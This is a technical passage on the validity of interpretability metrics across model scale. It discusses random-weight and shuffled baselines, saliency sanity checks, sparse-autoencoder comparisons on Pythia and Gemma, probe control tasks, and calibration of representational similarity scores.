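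Researchers can use existing models to test whether a score's trend with scale comes from how weight norms are distributed between layers. In a ReLU network, they can rescale neighbouring layers to have equal norms without changing the function, then recompute the score for every model in the family. If the trend disappears, it came from the distribution of norms. If it remains, that distribution doesn't explain it, although confidence and overall norm may still contribute. Researchers could control for confidence by dividing each model's logits by a constant chosen to give all the models the same average confidence.

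If a score is proportional to the squared weight norm, and the norm grows with the square root of training steps as it did in T5, then ten times as many steps will raise the score tenfold. Norm growth alone could therefore explain a tenfold rise but not a thirtyfold one. A real improvement could also produce a tenfold rise, and only an experiment that changes the norms separately would distinguish the two explanations.

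## Comparisons with randomly initialized models

Researchers can test a metric on a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, rather than on a trained network whose weights have been changed without altering its function. If the random network gets the same score as the trained one, that score can't be evidence of something the trained network learned.

This approach comes from research on *saliency maps*, input attributions that highlight the pixels behind an image's classification. Developers had mostly judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produces very similar images.

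### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, the *model parameter randomization test*, they compute a saliency map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random ones, and measure how similar the new map is to the old one. They usually randomize the layers in order from output to input, computing a new map at each step. For the network *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

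The *data randomization test* involves shuffling the labels of the training images and training a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If shuffling the diagnoses on a set of CT scans doesn't change the saliency maps, the maps can't explain how the network relates scans to diagnoses.

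The networks ranged from a small classifier of handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. When the labels were shuffled, its maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

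For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the measured similarity between the original and randomized models' maps depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the maps reflected this when they ignored the signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplying by the input explains much of why outlines remain visible. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the weights, and the digit's shape still shows in the map.

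### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results may reflect the images more than the methods. A random network may respond to a handwritten digit because the digit is the only thing in the image. A trained network should respond to it too, so even a perfect method could give similar maps for both. The task is a confound because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test.

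Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, each picture combines an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They support this with example maps, which the original study warned against relying on, but they knew from the task's design which object a correct map should highlight. Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not whether it does so on ordinary photographs, where people would use it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that no sanity check can settle a method's validity independently of the task.

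Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation does worse than plain gradients in the randomization test, but much better in a faithfulness test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the effect on the prediction. They attribute this conflict to the randomization test and identify two problems with it.

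One is that noise does well. A common measure of similarity between maps A and B, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.5, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

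The other problem is the order of randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, so a faithful saliency map must leave the lake dark whether the upper layers are trained or random. A good method's maps might therefore change only slowly as randomization moves down from the top layer, but this doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even after every layer was random.

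*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. One, *Smooth MPRT*, randomizes the network from the input upwards and averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. As expected, gradient methods did worse with it. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise that averaging can remove accounts for a small part of the original differences.

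*Efficient MPRT* drops the similarity measure and asks how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random:

score = (entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

Hedström and colleagues compute the entropy from a histogram of the map's values. If randomization raises it from 4.0 to 4.4, the score is 0.10. The histogram doesn't record where the values are in the picture, so if randomization moved all the highlighted pixels from a dog to the sky, the score would be 0 even though the map had changed completely. None of the ten methods Hedström and colleagues tested was best across their tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the score to evaluate explanations of remote-sensing images, so the sanity check is now itself a metric that needs validation.

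### Testing a metric instead of a method

These tests evaluate an explanation method, which passes if its explanations change when the network's weights are randomized. To test a metric, researchers explain both the trained and the random network, score both sets of explanations, and expect the random network's explanations to score lower. A method can pass its test even when the metric fails, because an autoencoder trained on the random network will learn different features from one trained on the original network, but the two sets of features may still get the same average score.

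Equal scores for trained and randomly initialized networks are a problem only for someone who treats the score as evidence that a network has learned interpretable concepts, or that larger networks learn more interpretable ones. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "vegetables", and its description is "the word vegetables". The description is accurate, so an auto-interpretability score should be high even if the network is random.

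### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Each model came in five versions:

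- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, each weight matrix drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings* (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) left in place
- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before training
- a control that uses the trained model but replaces every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appears

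Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, kept the 32 most active features for each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of these features and scored the descriptions by *fuzzing*, in which the model is given a description and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgments.

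The control scored at about chance, as it should. All three random versions scored close to the trained model. Scores rose with model size in both the trained and random models, and the gap between them narrowed. Random models have learned nothing at any size, so their scores must rise through one of the other ways size can affect the score. The grader can't be responsible, because the same Llama model graded everything. Someone who looked only at the trained models would have concluded that larger models have more interpretable features.

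The narrower gap is also a problem for using this score to study scale. If larger models learned more interpretable features and the score detected this, the gap between trained and randomly initialized models should have widened with scale.

### Why random models might improve with size

Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders are responsible. The expansion factor is fixed at 64, so the autoencoder grows with the width of the model, from 32,768 features for the smallest Pythia to 262,144 for the largest. The number of active features stays at 32 per token, so an average feature is active on one token in 1,024 in the smallest model and one in 8,192 in the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest autoencoder can't give each its own feature, while the largest has about five features for each token in the vocabulary. Larger autoencoders can therefore have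 more specific features, which should be easier to describe.

Their checks count against this explanation, though. On Pythia-160M, they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128, and the metrics stayed roughly stable. This eightfold range matches the difference in autoencoder size between the smallest and largest models. On Pythia-1B, even an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active features got similar auto-interpretability scores, although it reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

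Width itself could be the cause. Two random vectors in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of the smallest model and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of the largest. A wider random network therefore keeps the vectors for different tokens further apart, which may make them easier for an autoencoder to isolate. Researchers could test this by widening a random network while keeping the autoencoder's number of features fixed.

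The interpretable features in random networks may come from the text itself. Heap and colleagues point out that text already has a sparse structure, since any passage involves only a few of the many things a text could be about. Suppose the input to a layer is *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of *D* are the directions of those features. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *WDz*. The directions are now the columns of *WD*, but *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can still look for the same features. In small experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers even made word vectors look sparser.

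### Initial weights and matched norms

A trained network differs from its step-0 version in both its weight norms and what it has learned. The norms affect how much each layer adds to the residual stream. If the layers add little compared with the token's own vector, activations deep in the network still mostly represent the current token. In a random network, larger additions mix in more information from other tokens. Someone comparing a trained network with step 0 could therefore mistake the effect of different norms for an effect of learning.

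The versions with matched means and variances avoid most of this problem, because redrawing a large matrix's weights with the same mean and variance barely changes its norm. On several measures of autoencoder quality, these versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the norms are the reason.

Matrices with the same norm can differ in how much they stretch vectors. A random *n* × *n* matrix with entries of typical size *s* can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 2*s*√*n*, or 128*s* for *n* = 4,096. A matrix with the same norm but all its strength in one direction can stretch a vector by a factor of up to *sn*, or 4,096*s*. Training often concentrates strength in a few directions, so part of the difference between a trained network and a norm-matched random one may still come from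 how the weights are distributed.

### What token entropy reveals

The score does not capture one difference between the random and trained models' features. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate each feature most strongly and calculated how the feature's activation is distributed over different tokens. The entropy of this distribution is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and increases as the activation spreads over more tokens.

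For Pythia-6.9B, they print the score and entropy of 16 randomly sampled features per version, two from every fourth layer. The averages are:

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
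| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each entry averages only eight features, so a difference of less than about 0.1 between two scores could easily be due to chance. The difference in entropy is much clearer. In the later layers, features of the trained model spread over many tokens, while those of the random models remain tied to one or a few.

One feature in layer 28 of a random model is active only on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.000. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model is active on parts of celebrities' surnames, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and scores 0.900. Most researchers would find the surname feature more interesting, despite its lower score. The trained model may score lower than the random ones in its later layers because it has learned concepts that are harder to describe.

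High entropy alone is not evidence of learning, because the noise control has it too. Heap and colleagues found features with both high entropy and a high score only in the trained model. A metric could count these features, but it would need its own checks before anyone used it to compare models of different sizes.

Some of the printed descriptions also suggest that a feature can score highly with a wrong description. One feature of a random model is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude", yet it scores 0.946. The displayed passages may be unrepresentative, or the grader may be able to guess which marks are correct with little help from the description, for example because several passages have the same odd fragment marked. Scoring each feature with another feature's description would measure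 how much of the score the grader can get by guessing this way.

### Cases where random networks do worse

Earlier studies had found clearer differences. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and on a version with random weights. The random version produced many single-token features, and its other features made much less sense than the trained model's. Bricken and colleagues used activations from inside the layer's feed-forward network, whereas Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward even if the layers contribute nothing useful. This difference may be why random networks did better in the later study.

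In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of chess and Othello game transcripts and compared the autoencoders' features with the state of the board. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialized versions of the models did far worse. A chess transcript lists moves, so the model has to combine information from many tokens to represent where a knight is. A feature that only identifies the current token can't do that. As with Yona and Greenfeld's picture pairs, the comparison is informative when the test requires something that a random network can't provide.

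These results are compatible with the Pythia study. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores and say that autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. Their experiments cover only one model family, and the main comparison relies on one grader.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

A metric can also give high scores because of the tool that produces the explanations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the trained language model and randomizing parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones. In one baseline, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder and the activation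 thresholds. In the third, called *soft-frozen*, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the soft-frozen baseline came close to a fully trained autoencoder. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder. Graders using its feature descriptions were right 88% of the time, compared with 90%. It also did as well or better on RAVEL, a test that swaps feature values between prompts to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current metrics don't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

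The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore move each feature a long way towards a meaningful direction, and the feature's encoder is also free to learn.

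The fully frozen baselines are a better null, and most metrics distinguished them from trained autoencoders. These baselines explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and their RAVEL scores were around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a frozen encoder, the grader exceeded 70% accuracy using the feature descriptions for only about 30% of features, so auto-interpretability does fall when the activation patterns are random.

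The exception was *sparse probing*, which, like the classification tests of Gao and colleagues, uses the single best feature for each concept. In one setting, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features to choose from. Wider language models usually get larger autoencoders, so the effect may well grow with model size.

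Another experiment used autoencoders trained on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, where some features are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance. A trend in explained variance is therefore poor evidence of a trend in how many true features an autoencoder recovers.

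### Control tasks and causal maps

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy could mean that the activations represent the property clearly, or that the probe learned most of the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), distinguish these possibilities with a control task, in which the probe predicts a fixed random tag for each word in the vocabulary. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

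On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the random tags, the linear probe was about 71% accurate and the probe with a hidden layer about 93%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was therefore roughly 26 points for the linear probe and 4 points for the other. The part-of-speech accuracies alone did not show this difference.

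A probe on a wider model has more inputs, so it can memorize more. A linear classifier can usually fit random two-way labels for about twice as many points as it has inputs, which is about 1,000 points at a width of 512 and 8,000 at a width of 4,096. Probe accuracy could therefore rise with model size even if larger models represented parts of speech no more clearly. Subtracting the control accuracy at each width removes much of this effect, but using the same probe design at every width does not.

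Intervening on a network doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using and learn a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. They then copy one variable's value from one prompt to another and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

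They also showed this with randomly initialized language models on the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models can't do the task, but with a flexible enough map, the predicted and actual outputs agreed 100% of the time because the learned map supplied the missing computation. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps. This makes the test harder to pass, but its result then depends on the assumption that networks represent variables linearly.

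### Subtracting the random baseline

Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting a baseline at each model size, and random scores like these could serve as that baseline. If the random networks' weight norms match those of the trained models, the subtraction also removes much of the effect of overall weight norm. After subtraction, a score that rises equally in trained and random models would be flat across model sizes.

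A shrinking difference is harder to interpret because AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose a small trained model scores 0.80 and its random version 0.70, while a large trained model scores 0.91 and its random version 0.87. The difference falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but the share of the distance between the random baseline and a perfect score that training covers is nearly the same, at 33% for the small model and 31% for the large one. The narrowing gap in the Pythia study could be partly due to this ceiling, and plotting both the difference and the share of the remaining distance would help to identify the effect.

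It is also unclear whether the difference between trained and random models' scores should rise or fall with model size. If larger models learn more abstract features that are harder to describe, their scores could fall below those of their random versions, and the difference would become more negative as models grew, even though they had learned more. Comparing trained and random features with similar token entropy would reduce this problem, but it would leave out many of the trained models' most interesting features, because random models have few high-entropy features to compare them with.

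Detecting small differences also requires large samples. The reported Pythia-6.9B scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11 within each version. With 100 features per autoencoder, the trained-minus-random difference in one layer would have to change by more than about 0.04 between two model sizes to be distinguishable from sampling error. Averaging over layers would help, but researchers would also need several random versions of each model to measure how much the baseline varies.

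The most serious limitation of these comparisons is that they don't control for general capability. A random network predicts text no better than chance at any size, so subtracting its score from the trained model's score removes none of the effect of capability. If the difference rises with size, larger models may have more interpretable features, or the metric may rise because predictions improve.

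Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, which allow a closer comparison. Researchers could choose a large model's checkpoint whose prediction error equals that of a fully trained smaller model, then subtract a norm-matched random baseline from each model's score. If the large model still scored higher, neither width nor prediction accuracy would easily explain the difference, although the large model would have trained on fewer tokens.

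## Correcting similarity scores for width and depth

A *representational similarity* score measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally. Researchers use these scores to interpret a network by comparing it with others, since an explanation of one network may carry over to another that represents inputs in similar ways. To get a null baseline without a random network, they can shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, then recompute the score.

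In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim about similarity and scale. They propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. Better language models represented the captions more like the vision models represented the images. The researchers also offer reasons to expect convergence, such as that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

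### Two measures of similarity

A common measure is *linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let *X* be a table with a row for each of *n* inputs and a column for each of the *d*ₓ dimensions of the first network's representation, with the average subtracted from each column. Let *Y* be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To see what this measures, make a table for each network of the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it equals 1 when they are proportional. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change the score.

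*Mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN) uses only the *k* inputs closest to each input:

mKNN = average over inputs of (number of neighbours shared by both networks) / *k*

Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and reported, for each pair of models, the highest score over all pairs of layers. The highest of these scores was about 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours. They left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

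"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found only a "very weak trend". The paper argues that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. It also averaged each caption's representation over its words, after using only the last word gave no strong signal. Both choices are defensible, but a trend is weaker evidence for a metric when researchers chose the metric partly because it showed the trend.

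### Width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores by chance. One is width. Suppose two networks produce unrelated noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The covariance between a dimension of one and a dimension of the other is zero on average, but with *n* inputs its expected square is 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*ₓ*d*ᵧ such pairs of dimensions, so the expected sum of squares is

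*d*ₓ*d*ᵧ / (*n* − 1)

This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. For Gaussian noise of equal width *d*, the same kind of calculation gives a denominator of about *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1), so the chance score is

CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

The chance score for mKNN is *k*/(*n* − 1), because each network's neighbours are a random choice of *k* from the other *n* − 1 inputs. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, these formulas give:

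| Width | CKA by chance (calculated) | mKNN by chance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

CKA rises with the number of dimensions because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each table of dot products then has large numbers on the diagonal, which holds each input's dot product with itself, and small numbers elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike.

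Unlike Gaussian noise, real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average score over all shuffles as the geometric mean of the two networks' effective dimensions, divided by *n* − 1. If all the variation in a layer of width 4,096 is spread evenly over 50 directions, its effective dimension is 50, and two such layers would score only 0.05 by chance. A wider model therefore gets a higher chance score only if its activations spread over more directions. This seems to happen in practice. In pairs of vision models from the same family, Gröger and colleagues found that the correction for chance correlated 0.88 with the pair's total width.

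### Depth

The other confound comes from reporting the best pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. With more pairs to choose from, the highest score rises even if no layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over *M* pairs is at most

μ + 3σ√(ln *M*)

where μ is the average chance score and σ describes how much chance scores vary. In their simulations, the highest CKA between unrelated models rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

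With 1,024 inputs, however, random variation adds little to the maximum score. A formula from Shi and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for chance scores under a version of CKA without the width bias. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which would add less than 0.005. Differences in effective dimension between layers probably matter more. A deeper model has more layers, so it is more likely to have some with a high chance score, and taking the maximum favours those layers.

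### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both confounds with the following procedure:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum, as in the original study.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, then recompute all the similarities and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Sort the 501 maxima, including the original one, and use the 476th as the threshold. About 5% of shuffled scores are above it.
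5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold also become 0. Shuffling preserves each network's representations, including their width and effective dimension, and removes only the correspondence between the networks. Step 2 must repeat the search over layers because that search helped produce the reported score. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth.

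Rescaling the score after subtracting chance also matters. Suppose two networks would have a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited inputs. For Gaussian data with 1,024 inputs, the measured score would be about 0.33 at width 128 and 0.85 at width 4,096. Subtracting the chance scores leaves 0.22 and 0.05, which would wrongly suggest that the wider networks are less similar. Dividing each difference by the distance from chance to 1 gives 0.25 for both. In this simple case, calibration gives the score the same zero point and unit at every width, as measurement invariance requires.

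### One trend weakened and another survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each score, they calculated its correlation with the language model's capability before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
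| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes measures how closely one set of points can be rotated onto the other. It is slow to calibrate, so its figures come from 48 of the pairs.

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both CKA and mKNN, but the increase in CKA with capability weakened. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs or the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

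A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though an uncertain one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.81 if each of the 12 language models counts as one observation.

The chance mKNN score is about 0.01 for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount from each score and could hardly have changed the trend. The trend remains after calibration, which is good evidence that width and the number of layers didn't produce it, but this doesn't rule out confounds that shuffling doesn't correct for.

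### Disputes about the corrected trends

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 where chance would give 0.20, and another scores 0.46 where chance would give 0.45. The maximum is 0.50, but the threshold will be near 0.45 because the shuffled maximum usually comes from the second pair. The calibrated score is 0.09, whereas the first pair calibrated on its own would get 0.38. If larger models have more layers with high chance scores, the reduction from calibration grows with model size.

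They tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model:

| Family | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

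In Pythia, the raw score rose about four times as fast as the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed position, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs remains an open question. That seems right, though their evidence for any particular trend is weak. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few for a rank correlation to reach statistical significance.

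Another of their results is more troubling for both sides. Huh and colleagues had truncated unusually large activations before comparing models. With truncation, the halfway layers of BLOOMZ gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after subtracting chance. Without it, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A preprocessing choice that most readers would skip over reversed even the kind of trend that had remained after calibration.

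In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the connections that two models' trees shared. This count also rose with capability after calibration. However, it correlated 0.968 with mKNN across the 204 pairs, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared connections join an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as mKNN and adds little independent support. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared connections to match, the trend flattened, consistent with Gröger and colleagues' findings about distances.

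mKNN also depends on how many inputs researchers use. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for each image's ten nearest neighbours in larger and larger collections. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same few cars as neighbours of a car, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. The rise with language-model capability was also much weaker with a million images, and it levelled off for recent models even in the original setup.

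Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. In Messick's terms, the original score underrepresents the construct, since a shared representation of reality should include the detail. Shi and colleagues add that ten neighbours among millions cover much shorter distances than ten among a thousand, so the two tests measure different things. In both studies, the score stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

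Some researchers still consider the case for convergence strong. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but also asks how depth, width and modality bias the scores. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for networks that learn by matching two observations of the same scene. If the pairs are good enough, networks trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation.

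However, their experiments are evidence against size being the main cause. A 109-million-parameter text model of this kind aligned better with two leading families of vision models than any ordinary language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. Among ordinary language models, size may matter mostly because it compensates for training data that pairs parts of the same document instead of two views of the same scene.

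### Other ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. At width 2,048, the chance CKA for Gaussian noise is 0.67 with 1,024 inputs and 0.08 with 25,000. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and a corrected version of CKA for layers of width 1,024 and 2,048. A shuffled control gave at most 0.00054.

The corrected version, *debiased CKA*, leaves out the terms that compare an input with itself, which cause most of the width bias. Its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. Gröger and colleagues found that their calibration closely matches debiased CKA for single pairs of layers, but debiased CKA doesn't correct for searching over layers.

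The two main studies disagree about what calibration does to this version. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by 0.06 or less. The smaller change is easier to understand, because calibration has little to subtract from a score with no width bias. One study calculated trends across all pairs and the other within families, but this difference alone doesn't explain why calibration had such different effects.

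Debiased CKA still has some bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that its denominator is biased when researchers record only a sample of neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but less so for language models, where researchers can read every neuron in a layer. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance, and proposes a different distance that does have one. Shuffling, by contrast, works for almost any similarity score without a new derivation.

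### What shuffling leaves in

Shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity with other uninteresting causes. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, were more similar to language models than other vision models were. This similarity isn't due to chance, but shared exposure to text can explain it without convergence on reality. Language models also commonly train on Wikipedia, the source of the test captions, and larger models may memorize more of it.

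Two networks that process the same images can also be similar because of the images. Even a network with random weights tends to keep nearly identical photographs close together. Shuffling destroys this similarity as well as any that the networks learned, so both count as above chance. Only a comparison with random networks would reveal how much comes from the images. The problem is smaller when one network sees images and the other sees captions.

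The shuffle also assumes that the inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that if the networks were unrelated, any pairing would be as likely as any other. Suppose half the test images show churches and half show football matches. Two models that can tell churches from football but agree on nothing else would score well above the shuffled baseline. To test for finer agreement, researchers would have to shuffle images only within each group. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles like this for grouped data.

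General capability also remains a confound after this correction, because the reported trend is a correlation with language-model performance. Partial correlations could in principle separate capability from size, but 12 language models are too few to do this reliably.

### Shuffles for other interpretability scores

An interpretability score has a natural shuffle if it depends on matching two sets of things, and researchers can break the match without changing either set:

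| Score | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability score | Descriptions among features |
| Known concept alignment | Labels among concepts |
| Independence loss | Tokens in one of the two representations |
| Probe accuracy | Tags among words |
| Retrieval of training text that states a fact | Facts among questions |

Other scores have nothing to shuffle. An autoencoder's reconstruction error compares activations with their own reconstruction, and concept contribution divides up a single prediction. These scores would need a different null baseline, such as random weights.

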